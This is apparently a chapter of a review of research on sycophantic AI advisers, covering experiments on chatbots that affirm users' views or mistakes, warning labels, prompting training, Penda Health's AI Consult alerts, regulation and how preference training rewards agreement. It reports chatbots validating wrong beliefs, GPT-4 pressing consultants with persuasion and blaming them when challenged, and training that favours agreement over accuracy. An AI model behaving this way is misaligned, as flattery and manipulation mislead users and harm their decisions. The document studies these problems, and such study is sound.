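Keeping a clinician's opinion from a model takes special software or unusual discipline, and most people who consult a chatbot tell it what they think. Several recent experiments examined the effects of giving people a chatbot that had access to their view and favoured it. In two of them, researchers also tried to protect users, one team with warning labels and the other with training. Almost all the participants were lay people or students.

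### Approval after a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied people who ask an AI about a personal conflict. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where strangers judge who is at fault in a dispute. Forum users had judged all 2,000 writers to be in the wrong. On average, the models affirmed the writer's behaviour in 51% of cases.

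Three experiments with 2,405 Americans measured the effect of such approval. In the first two, participants imagined having written one of four such posts and read a reply that approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an approving or a disapproving chatbot over eight turns. Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, how far they thought they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows the effect of approval compared with disapproval.

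| Experiment | Belief that one was right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, replies in a warm or machine-like tone | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, reply said to come from a person or an AI | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.03 | −0.49 |

In letters to the other person, 50% of participants who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. The approving replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. A sycophantic model might similarly leave out findings that count against a physician's diagnosis.

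The second experiment was also an early test of a warning. Participants who thought an AI had written the reply trusted it less than those who thought a person had, but its approval influenced them just as much.

These effects are differences between approving and disapproving replies. No group received a neutral reply, and Cheng and colleagues explain that people often read neutral replies as approval. Without a neutral group, some of the gap may come from the disapproving chatbot making people doubt themselves. In the live chats, nobody had judged who was at fault, so participants who came away surer of themselves weren't necessarily mistaken.

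### Students whose chatbot shared their mistakes

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) used a task with right answers. They asked 24 undergraduates to repair two short machine-learning programs, each with four planted errors, and gave them a different chatbot for each program. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. Before either one replied, another model, which had the solutions, sent it a list of the mistaken beliefs in the student's message. One chatbot had instructions to be sycophantic, while the other had no extra instructions and usually corrected the mistakes.

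The researchers scored each repaired program by how much of the possible improvement the student had achieved:

improvement = (student's program − faulty program) / (fully repaired program − faulty program)

Each term is the program's F1 score, a measure of how well it classifies new cases. On average, students achieved 49% of the possible improvement with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one, which was not significantly better than leaving the program alone. The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval for the gap of roughly 17 to 72 percentage points, so the harm was probably real but its size is very uncertain. In 47% of exchanges with the sycophantic chatbot, students acted on unhelpful advice that confirmed a misconception, compared with 3% with the corrective one.

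The students rated the two chatbots as equally helpful and reliable, and in interviews 71% said they had noticed no difference.

All the students wrote down what they thought was wrong with the program before they opened the chatbot, but this didn't protect them. No group skipped this step, so they might have done even worse without it. Bo and colleagues had added it after pilot sessions in which learners asked open questions, such as what was wrong with the code. These questions revealed little about what the learners believed, so the two chatbots behaved alike. The researchers therefore encouraged participants to start from their own hypotheses, which gave the sycophantic chatbot something to agree with.

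This remark about pilot sessions only weakly supports using a blind second opinion, because it is not a measured result. It is also an example of how committing to an answer first can backfire if the written answer ends up in the chat.

The 45-point gap overstates what a user would gain by switching to an ordinary, less sycophantic chatbot. A model with the answer key identified the student's wrong beliefs for the corrective chatbot, and a physician's chatbot has no answer key. The experiment also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether students would have done better alone than with the sycophantic one.

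### Thirty decisions with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann did include decisions made without AI, and their results look very different. They recruited 1,510 American adults, each of whom completed ten of 30 tasks from economics and related fields, such as sharing money with a stranger, forecasting a company's earnings or estimating a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning. On some tasks they then decided without AI, on others they chatted for a few minutes with a chatbot in the style of ChatGPT, and on the rest they chatted with a more sycophantic version instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. The suggested opening message to the chatbot included the participant's leaning.

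Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. To find out whether this pushed people further in the direction they already favoured, Conlon and Schwardmann compared those who leaned towards a high choice, such as giving the stranger a lot, with those who leaned towards a low one:

change in polarisation = effect of the chat on people leaning high − effect of the chat on people leaning low

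Without AI, the final choices of people leaning high and people leaning low were 1.03 standard deviations apart. The ordinary chatbot lowered the first group's choices by 0.11 standard deviations and raised the second group's by 0.10, so the gap shrank by about 0.22, or a fifth. Of 249 researchers who made predictions beforehand, 82% expected the gap to grow.

Sycophancy still had drawbacks. In the more sycophantic version, the share of arguments that supported the participant's leaning rose from 62% to 77%, and the gap between the groups was almost the same as without AI. On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations. The more sycophantic one seems to have reduced them less, though the difference wasn't always significant, and it made participants more certain of their answers. A physician who used a sycophantic model might likewise be more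 confident and less accurate than if she had used an ordinary one.

The two versions allow a rough estimate of how much ordinary sycophancy limits the narrowing of the gap. When the share of supporting arguments was 15 percentage points higher, the gap narrowed by 0.18 standard deviations less, or 0.012 per point. If the relationship is linear, a chatbot that gave equal numbers of arguments for and against would have narrowed the gap by about 0.36 standard deviations instead of 0.22. Ordinary sycophancy would then have prevented about two fifths of the narrowing that an even-handed chatbot could have produced. The estimate is speculative because nobody tested an even-handed chatbot, and the sycophantic instructions also changed how much the chatbot flattered participants.

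The experiment's ordinary chatbot was fairly typical of those on the market. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, though 65% were less one-sided than the ordinary chatbot. Models released since 2024 showed no significant trend over time. This one-sidedness is milder than giving way on a diagnosis, but it resembles the simulated chatbot that gave only true information but selected which facts to share. The paper is from May 2026 and doesn't cover the newest models.

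### Worse than a better adviser, better than none

These results conflict less than they appear to because each experiment compared the sycophantic adviser with a different alternative. Cheng's team compared it with an adviser that disapproved, Bo's team with one that had information about the user's mistakes, and Conlon and Schwardmann with no adviser. A sycophantic adviser can be worse than an honest one and still better than none, as in the example with two diagnoses.

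A neutral adviser would be another useful comparison. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares a sycophantic AI with one that sets out several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing, and two of its studies add a third AI that challenges the user. This design can separate the effects of approval and disapproval, but it may be hard to apply to personal conflicts if people take a neutral reply as approval.

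The advisers also differed in how much useful information they supplied. In one task, people decided how many dull counting jobs to do for pay. The ordinary chatbot gave useful information when it told a participant who was leaning towards many jobs that such work often takes longer than people expect. A chatbot advising on a quarrel has only one side's account. The sycophantic debugging chatbot had information about which beliefs were wrong, but its instructions discouraged it from saying so. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, the balance of arguments predicted people's choices better than flattery did. A model that is polite about a wrong diagnosis but still mentions the sudden onset of the headache may therefore do little harm.

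The effect of sycophancy may also depend on the subject. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that it could do more harm where identity is at stake, and few people have their self-respect invested in a forecast of company earnings. Their own moral tasks showed no such pattern, but those tasks involved small sums and strangers. Politics may fall somewhere between these cases. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed political topics with chatbots. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, standard models had no effect on attitudes in those experiments, but versions explicitly told to be sycophantic, or the opposite, sometimes did.

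Like the economic tasks, diagnosis has a right answer, and the model has a lot of relevant information. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians' scores rose by 7 points with a model that had often copied their diagnoses, which also suggests that a sycophantic adviser can be better than none. But a physician who has settled on migraine has more to lose by changing her mind than someone with a passing preference in an online task. An average improvement can also hide cases in which the model supported a physician's wrong diagnosis. For a hospital that already uses a chatbot, comparing it with a less sycophantic one is more relevant than comparing it with no AI, and all three experiments suggest that the less sycophantic one would do better.

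### Warning labels

Warning users about sycophancy makes sense if they don't notice it themselves. Warnings are cheap, and lawmakers have shown interest in them, mostly in notices that the chatbot is an AI. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this notice and two stronger ones in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*.

The 2,610 participants each discussed a real conflict with GPT-4o over eight turns. The model had instructions to treat the participant's behaviour as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label, while the others saw one of three labels in a banner that stayed above the chat. The basic label stated only that the chatbot was an AI and not a human. The sycophancy label warned that it might agree with users and validate them even when they were wrong. The impact label added that this harms people's relationships and well-being.

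The basic label had no detectable effect on any outcome, perhaps because people typing to a chatbot already know what it is. The two stronger labels lowered trust in the chatbot and made it seem less objective, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. They also made participants less inclined to use it again, but did not change how understood and cared for they felt.

None of the labels had a statistically significant effect on the more important outcomes, which were how sure participants were that they were right and how willing they were to repair the relationship. A non-significant result can mean that a label doesn't work or that the experiment was too imprecise to detect an effect, so Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance that the smallest effect worth caring about was d = 0.15. (Cohen's d, like Hedges' g in the medical trials, is measured in standard deviations.) If the whole confidence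 interval lies below 0.15, the label had no effect of that size. If the interval includes both 0 and 0.15, the result is inconclusive. In the table, a positive number means that the label helped.

| Outcome | Label | Benefit (d) | 95% confidence interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less sure of being right | Basic | 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.15 | Borderline |
| | Sycophancy | 0.08 | −0.03 to 0.19 | Inconclusive |
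| | Impact | 0.09 | −0.02 to 0.20 | Inconclusive |
| More willing to repair | Basic | 0.03 | −0.08 to 0.14 | Firm null |
| | Sycophancy | 0.06 | −0.05 to 0.17 | Inconclusive |
| | Impact | −0.01 | −0.12 to 0.09 | Firm null |

Only two of the six results are firm evidence of no effect, and neither concerns the sycophancy label, the intervention a hospital would be most likely to copy. That label may have slightly improved both outcomes.

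Whether a small benefit matters depends on how much harm there is to undo. The confidence intervals Cheng's team published for their live chats imply that approval, compared with disapproval, made people surer of being right by about 0.63 standard deviations and less willing to repair the relationship by about 0.26. At the top of its confidence interval, either the sycophancy label or the impact label would undo about a third of the added certainty. For willingness to repair, the threshold of 0.15 is more than half of the effect. Even the basic label's firm null result allows for a benefit of 0.14, which would undo about half the harm. The impact label's result is more discouraging because it excludes a benefit that would undo more than about a third.

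The paper's title suggests that labels change what people think of the AI but not how it influences them. The evidence for that contrast is weaker than the title implies. The impact label made the chatbot seem less objective by 0.11 standard deviations and made people less sure of being right by 0.09. Only the first effect was statistically significant, but the two are nearly the same size. A label with the same small effect on every measure could have produced most of these results, although the impact label's lack of effect on willingness to repair fits the title's claim.

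Even on the most generous reading, the labels had little effect. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a warning changes people's considered opinion of the chatbot, while sycophancy may work through the feeling of being understood, which the labels didn't change. People may also accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them. In the formal models, the simulated informed user benefited from knowing about sycophancy because she could calculate how far to discount each report, which a warning label doesn't help people do.

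The calculations with two diagnoses supported warning users to discount an AI's agreement and take its objections seriously. The sycophancy label roughly matches the first half of that advice, but this experiment couldn't test the second half because the chatbot was told to side with the user and so raised few objections. It was also told not to suggest any action unless the user asked about one, so a participant who stopped believing it would still not have heard that she ought to apologise.

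Researchers seem to have tested warnings against sycophancy in only one other setting, political discussion. Ibrahim and colleagues report that Marvel and Ju (2026), in *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models*, found that warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI produces. That agrees with the results on personal conflicts, but Ibrahim and colleagues summarize the study in one sentence, without a sample size or confidence interval, so their summary doesn't show whether labels have a small effect or none.

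People who already worry about sycophancy may respond to AI much as others do. Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants what they saw as the downsides of AI. The chatbot changed the choices of those who named sycophancy or flattery about as much as everyone else's. This suggests that awareness alone doesn't greatly change how people use the advice, although the changes were mostly beneficial and so don't show a failure to resist harm.

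### Training in critical prompting

Training can go further than a warning by teaching users how their prompts invite agreement, so that they can write different ones. In *Ask don't tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues tested models without human users and found that statements, especially confident ones, draw more sycophancy than questions do. "Could this be anything other than migraine?" should therefore be safer than "This is her usual migraine." Similarly, when Lopez and colleagues tested GPT-5, an admission of doubt removed the damage from a clinician's mistaken notes. But researchers wrote these prompts, and users in the middle of a task may not write such prompts even if they know how.

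Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, tested whether training changes what happens in real conversations. Sixty people with little experience of chatbots imagined themselves in four emergency scenarios. In each, they ranked items by their value for survival on their own, discussed the problem with GPT-4o and then submitted a final ranking. The researchers compared the results with experts' rankings. GPT-4o didn't have the experts' answers, so it was in the same position as a model that a clinician consults, unlike the debugging chatbots.

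The training came after the second scenario. Everyone watched a short video about AI that mentioned sycophancy. The control group of 28 then learned five general rules for writing clear prompts. The other 32 learned to watch for signs that the AI was just agreeing with them and five ways to prevent it. These included asking for criticism, asking for evidence and leaving their own assumptions out of the prompt, which lets users set up their own version of the blind second opinion.

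Participants' first rankings contained an average of 2.2 items that didn't belong among the experts' top six. Each additional wrong item in a participant's ranking was associated with about 0.25 more wrong items in the AI's advice, so the AI was least useful to the people who most needed help. Some of this may not be sycophancy. A scenario that is hard for people may also be hard for GPT-4o, and no group got advice generated without their rankings.

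The results of the training depend on how one measures copying. Suppose a participant ranks a compass third when it shouldn't be in the top six. An AI that also ranks it third has mirrored the error exactly, but one that ranks it fifth has still carried the error over.

| Measure | Effect of critical prompting, compared with general training |
|---|---|
| AI puts the user's wrong item in the same position | Odds fell by 74% (odds ratio 0.26, 95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.73) |
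| AI includes the user's wrong item anywhere in its list | No significant change (odds ratio about 1.2) |
| Accuracy of the user's final ranking | No significant change |

In the example, the trained participant's AI moves the compass from third place to fifth, and she still packs it. The training may have made the copying less obvious without making the advice more independent. That could be a disadvantage if exact copying makes users suspicious.

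That interpretation assumes that the second result is a real null, but the estimate is too imprecise to establish that. The published standard error implies a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of about 0.5 to 2.6, so the training could have halved the odds that the AI repeated a wrong item or more than doubled them. Some of the drop in the first result may also have been a return to normal, because before the training the AI had followed participants in the critical-prompting group more closely on a related measure, how closely the order of the wrong items matched.

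Both groups had already heard about sycophancy in the first video, so the experiment shows what detailed instruction adds to a brief warning, but not whether either is better than nothing. It also doesn't show whether participants used what they had learned, though Koyuturk and colleagues plan to analyse which strategies they adopted. If hardly anyone left their own ranking out of the prompt, the problem is habit, and software that withholds the ranking automatically could still work. If many left it out and the errors still carried over, the model may simply be prone to the same errors as the users.

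When the AI repeated all of a participant's wrong items instead of none, the score of its advice fell by 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the participant's final score fell by only 0.09. The drop in the advice's score is partly true by definition, because wrong items lower the score of any list that contains them. Still, the smaller drop in the final score suggests that most of the damage to the advice didn't reach the final decision. One reason may be that participants who get their own mistakes back are no worse off than before. They do miss out on being corrected, but that loss is hard to see without an independent adviser for comparison.

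### The missing trial

No published experiment appears to have tested a forcing step with professionals whose AI could agree with their mistakes. Such an experiment needs qualified participants, a live model that receives their opinions, and a compulsory step that only some participants have to complete. Each of the closest experiments lacks at least one of these.

| Experiment | Participants | Could the AI echo them? | What the researchers varied |
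|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues | Lay people | No | Forced step |
| Lahore trial of nudges | Physicians | No | Accuracy reminder and traffic light |
| Everett and colleagues | Physicians | Yes, if they answered first | Who answered first |
| Bo and colleagues, debugging | Students | Yes | Sycophancy of the chatbot |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Lay people | Yes | Warning label |
| Koyuturk and colleagues | Lay people | Yes | Training |

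The trial by Everett and colleagues comes nearest to testing this, but it combined having users commit to an answer first with having them tell the model that answer. The experiments with warning banners and user training also used an AI that could echo its users, but users could easily ignore the banners and did not have to apply the training.

The size of the trial may be one obstacle. The meta-analysis of reasoning tools in medicine implied a gain of about 4 percentage points, for example from 60% to 64% of cases correct. A trial would need roughly 2,300 diagnoses in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that gain. If each physician diagnosed six vignettes, each group would need nearly 400 physicians, or more if each physician's answers tend to resemble one another. The trial would have to be larger still if it also compared a model that had seen the physicians' opinions with one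 that hadn't.

If the forced step raised accuracy by 10 points, about 60 physicians per group could be enough to detect it. Recruiting that many is feasible, since Barrit and colleagues recruited 225 for their trial of a misleading model. But a trial of that size could easily miss a smaller benefit. A null result would then be ambiguous, like several in the label experiment, because the remedy might do nothing or might help a little.

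## Forced checks in routine work

Participants in an experiment have to complete a check that is built into the task, but people at work can skip it, click through it or never think of it. How much of the benefit found in experiments reaches patients and clients therefore depends partly on how people handle these checks in routine work.

### What users do of their own accord

Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments that some 54,000 people wrote on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT in the second half of 2025. The paper also summarises an earlier user study in which people reported asking again to verify an answer, requesting alternatives, changing the chatbot's standing instructions and using it less. The Reddit users described similar habits. By a rough word count,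 about 8% of the discussions concerned custom prompts or instructions against sycophancy.

Some users devised their own tests. One, who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up, deliberately proposed weak business ideas and found that it supported them all. Others asked the same question with a different slant, tried it on a rival chatbot or pretended to be someone else. Another user suggested that someone who suspects a banana allergy ask about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas without mentioning the suspicion, which keeps it from influencing the answer.

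These accounts show what people try, but not how often it works. Most of the tactics change the question or the chatbot, and few make users re-examine their own view. Some users just learned to skip the compliments. That saves time, but compliments are only the most visible sign of sycophancy, and skipping them does not correct a one-sided choice of arguments.

AI companies recommend much the same tactics. According to Noshin and colleagues, OpenAI suggests custom instructions, while Anthropic's list includes neutral wording, checking other sources, starting a new conversation and talking to someone you trust. Noshin and colleagues call this guidance inadequate, but they did not test whether it works. They found that users complain and improvise.

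### Who notices and who minds

All these tactics require the user to suspect something. In the debugging experiment by Bo and colleagues, seven of the 24 students described a difference between the chatbots related to sycophancy. Five noticed another difference, such as tone or formatting, and 12 noticed none. Neither frequent chatbot use nor familiarity with the subject predicted who noticed. One student who did poorly with the sycophantic chatbot blamed their own uninformed questions.

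The sycophantic chatbot harmed frequent users less, lowering their scores on a combined measure of accuracy and confidence by about 4 points, compared with about 22 for infrequent users. Experience may therefore partly protect people even when they can't say what is wrong, although 24 students are too few to be sure. Clinicians may find sycophancy harder to spot because, as Lopez and colleagues point out, a clinician's own diagnosis can come back looking like independent analysis.

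*The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (Noshin and Sultana, 2026) includes workplace examples from the same Reddit data. One user described a conflict with a colleague, and ChatGPT endorsed every suspicion. The user later concluded that there had been no real conflict. Another wanted help with dismissing a colleague and got an email that portrayed the colleague as a villain. Both users noticed the problem, but people who acted on such advice without noticing would have had no reason to post about it.

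Some people who notice sycophancy like it. In the word count by Noshin and colleagues, positive reactions appeared in 10.0% of discussions and negative reactions in 9.5%. The people who welcomed sycophancy were often dealing with trauma, poor mental health or isolation.

The preference also appears in ordinary tasks. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss policy questions and 198 others get feedback on emails, each using one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. In a separate test with a user who kept objecting, the version told to put accuracy before agreement was right 81.9% of the time, and the version without special instructions 59.6%. Yet participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and trusted it less than the one without special instructions. Their final emails were about equally good with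 every version.

These results suggest that a hospital that let its staff vote on which model to use might end up with the more agreeable one. Clinicians could tolerate contradiction better when a missed bleed is at stake, but the experiment didn't test that. The two versions told to be sycophantic got no better ratings than the ordinary one.

### Consultants who questioned the model

A professional who doubts a model's answer will often just ask the model to justify it. Researchers logged what happened when 72 Boston Consulting Group employees did this with GPT-4. The consultants had to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment, and they entered 4,339 prompts. Walsh describes the model's replies in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, an MIT Sloan School of Management article.

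When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 repeated it with more statistics. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be thorough, but kept its conclusion. In response to further questions, it used a wider mix of appeals to logic, credibility and rapport. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the volume of unrequested data could overwhelm users and lead them to override their own judgement.

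This seems to be the opposite of what Kim and colleagues found in their tests, where several models dropped correct answers after mild objections. Answer length may explain part of the difference, since investment recommendations are long and most models in those tests dropped long answers less often than one-word ones. In both settings, the model's reaction to a challenge was a poor guide to whether its first answer was right. Polite wording was also unreliable, since GPT-4 could tell a consultant that his assessment was correct and still not change its recommendation.

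Downes, a commentator on educational technology, objects that the study used GPT-4 from 2023 and doubts that the task had a correct answer. The second objection is more serious, because without one it is hard to tell an unjustified defence of an answer from a reasonable one. The company in the task was also fictional, so the study shows how consultants check a model on their own, but not what happens in work for a real client.

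The researchers concluded that human oversight of this kind is compromised. They recommend checking facts outside the chat and having a separate model criticise the output. Checking facts outside the chat fits the medical trials, where a second look helped most when it brought in new information.

A user who challenges a model can also be blamed in its reply. Walsh quotes a reply in which GPT-4 apologised for the confusion and added that the consultant had apparently not provided any financial data. Noshin and Sultana quote a Reddit user who objected to false information and was told that he or she had misunderstood. Users who get such replies may stop challenging the model.

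### Alerts and checklists under time pressure

Hospitals used compulsory interruptions long before chatbots, mostly pop-up warnings about drug doses and interactions. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) reviewed the research and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts. Many of the overrides were reasonable, because many alerts were irrelevant to the patient. But physicians who get used to dismissing irrelevant alerts may also dismiss an important one out of habit.

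Staff can also record a checklist as complete without carrying it out. Levy, Senter and colleagues (2012) observed 142 operations on children for *Implementing a Surgical Checklist*, at a hospital whose records showed full compliance with its pre-incision checklist. No team carried out every item, and the average was four out of 13. Similarly, a hospital that requires a diagnostic timeout before discharge could have a record of every timeout even if its clinicians rarely reconsidered a diagnosis.

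### Interrupting only when something looks wrong

One way to avoid this fatigue is to interrupt clinicians only when there seems to be a problem. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, took this approach with a tool called AI Consult. Most Penda patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. An early version of AI Consult gave feedback only on request. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored advice that was correct.

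Penda therefore rebuilt it to run in the background. Whenever a clinician finishes a part of the record, such as the history, diagnosis or prescription, GPT-4o reviews what she has written so far. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell marks advice that she can open or ignore. A red alert is a pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing, but she can leave her decision unchanged.

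*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covered 39,849 visits. OpenAI funded the study and helped to analyse it. Penda randomly gave the tool to half of its clinicians. For the others, the software generated the same alerts but didn't display them, so the researchers could compare how many visits in each group ended with an unresolved red alert.

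At the start, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups had an unresolved red alert, so forcing clinicians to acknowledge the alerts had changed little. Penda found several causes, including a slow system that delayed alerts and clinicians who wrote their notes after the patient had left for the pharmacy, when it was awkward to change the plan. Penda cut the average response time to under three seconds, coached its staff and showed clinicians how they ranked against colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest.

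Errors followed the same pattern. In the first month, clinicians with the tool made 6% fewer diagnostic errors and 4% fewer treatment errors than those without it, differences that could be due to chance. Over the next seven weeks, the reductions were 16% and 13%. Judging from the published figures, about 29% of visits had a diagnostic error with the tool, compared with 35% without it.

Part of the improvement came before any alert appeared. By the end, the tool's first reading was red in 35% of visits with clinicians who had the tool, compared with 45% to 50% for those who didn't. Clinicians with the tool may have learned to avoid common mistakes, or to write notes that didn't trigger a red reading. The least responsive tenth of clinicians improved for a while and then got worse again.

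### Better notes, similar outcomes

A second study at Penda, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues), tested AI Consult without the extra encouragement. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed their patients for 14 days.

| | Korom and colleagues | Agweyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
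| Period in 2025 | January to April | April to July |
| Size | 39,849 visits | 9,691 patients |
| Encouragement to use the tool | Coaching and comparison with colleagues | None added for the trial |
| Response to red alerts | Visits with an unresolved alert fell to 20% | 19.5% fully followed, 57.3% partly, 23.2% not at all |
| Quality of care, judged from the notes | 16% fewer diagnostic and 13% fewer treatment errors | Odds of a better rating about 1.7 times as high for both diagnosis and treatment |
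| Patients' results, with and without the tool | 3.8% and 4.3% not feeling better | Treatment failed in 2.2% and 2.0% |

Neither study found a significant difference in patient outcomes. In the trial, treatment failure was slightly more common with the tool, but after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower (95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). The adjustment matters because some clinics contributed far more patients to one group than to the other. The trial was designed to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

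It could also miss rare but important cases. One clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that without the tool she would have sent home an infant who turned out to have a heart defect.

The ratings of care are harder to interpret because reviewers in both studies judged the visit from the clinician's notes. AI Consult flags gaps in those notes as well as possible mistakes in tests, diagnosis and treatment. Better notes can mean better care, but a clinician can also clear an alert by adding a sentence, without treating the patient differently.

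An expert panel in the trial reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% at least mostly safe and appropriate. It found the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. Clinicians had completely ignored the advice in only 232 cases, so they must have followed at least part of it in most of the unjustified ones. Counting only ignored alerts would have missed those cases.

The tool added little or no time. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes with or without it, while participants in one of the physician trials had about 12 minutes for each written case. Most clinics wouldn't have time for a compulsory pause with every patient, so interrupting only when something looks wrong is probably the most practical form of forcing.

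AI Consult has a serious weakness in catching echoed errors, because it reads the clinician's diagnosis and the notes that led to it rather than giving a blind second opinion. If the model accepts a mistaken diagnosis, the clinician sees a green tick and no pop-up. Physicians who reviewed visits for Korom and colleagues found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of those where AI Consult's last rating of the diagnosis was green, and in 46.2% of those where it was red. The colours were therefore informative, although two reviewers of the same visit often disagreed.

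Nobody knows how many of those green ticks were sycophantic, because the model may have missed the error regardless of what the clinician had written. Penda could find out, because its software can already run without showing its output. A hidden version could be given each record without the clinician's diagnosis and generate its own. Penda could then count how often the visible version had approved a diagnosis that conflicted with the hidden version's.

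### How rules divide the burden

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it and stay aware of automation bias. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as many medical devices.

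Even then, the duty may do little about sycophancy, because Article 14 describes users relying too much on a system's output but doesn't mention output that depends on the user's opinion. Awareness alone may not help much either, judging by the experiment with warning labels. A general chatbot that a physician opens on her own phone probably isn't a high-risk system, because its maker doesn't sell it for diagnosis.

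US law relies more directly on the user's check. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises clinicians can escape regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can review the basis for each recommendation themselves, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. In its 2022 guidance explaining the conditions, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned that automation bias grows when a decision is urgent. The FDA revised its guidance in January 2026, relaxing the rules for some software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

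Being able to review a recommendation offers less protection than this condition implies. Physicians who used CORA, the dermatology assistant, could read the passages behind its answers but were still often misled when a passage seemed to support a wrong answer. Physicians have even less reason to look closely when an AI agrees with their own diagnosis and gives reasons for it.

Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult fell outside its scope, and clinicians in the trial kept full responsibility for their patients.

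### Should the professional stay responsible?

There are good reasons to leave the final decision, and responsibility for it, with the professional. She can examine the patient, order a test and find out what is missing from the record. She also has to be free to refuse bad advice. The expert panel in the Penda trial judged 42 of the 1,000 red alerts to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, and a clinician who had to obey every alert would have followed those too. The AI's maker also can't control how a professional describes a case or what she asks.

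Liability also gives her a reason to check. In the earlier calculation, a right answer was worth 10, the effort of doing the task alone counted as 4 and the AI was wrong 20% of the time, so checking was worthwhile if it took less effort than 0.2 × (10 − 4), or 1.2. If the threat of a lawsuit doubled the value of a right answer to 20, that limit would rise to 0.2 × (20 − 4), or 3.2. But the incentive is weaker when the AI echoes a user's own mistake, because a user who takes its agreement as independent confirmation thinks an error is unlikely.

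In *Ask ChatGPT*, a review of chatbot risks for individual users, Wang and Kantarcioglu (2025) write that users "remain fully responsible for the final content" and that better prompts can't fully eliminate sycophantic responses. Users are then responsible for a fault they can reduce but not remove, and often can't see. In the trial by Barrit and colleagues, most of the physicians whom a misleading model led into harmful decisions reported nothing unusual about it.

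The stronger objection to the strict position is that it lets the maker treat sycophancy as the user's problem. A physician sees one answer to one prompt, while the maker can run thousands of cases with and without a clinician's opinion and measure how often that opinion changes a correct answer. The maker also decides whether to train the model for approval, and the ratings Naveed and Fain collected suggest that this would favour a less accurate assistant. If the law holds only the physician responsible, the maker has less reason than the physician to measure the problem, even though it is better placed to do so.

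Employers seem to share some of the responsibility. At Penda, the gains came after managers had fixed the software's speed, changed when clinicians wrote their notes and followed up on unresolved alerts. An individual clinician could not have arranged any of this. It seems fair to hold a physician responsible for ignoring a patient's sudden headache. It is much harder to justify holding her alone responsible for not knowing that the AI's second opinion was a copy of her own, if neither the hospital nor the software's maker had checked how often that happens.

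## Changing the model instead of the user

To make a model less sycophantic, a developer first has to know why it agrees too readily. Researchers have looked for the cause mainly in the later stages of training, when people or other models rate the model's replies and the developer adjusts it to earn better ratings.

### How ratings can reward agreement

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Human raters compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the preference model, which scores replies by how much people would like them. They then adjust the assistant to produce high-scoring replies more often. If the raters favour replies that agree with the user, the preference model will score agreement highly and the assistant will learn to agree.

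Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested parts of this chain on the assistants of that time. They had GPT-4 note how replies differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, in 15,000 pairs that people had compared for the AI company Anthropic. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which reply people chose, even after allowing for the other features. However, no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful replies.

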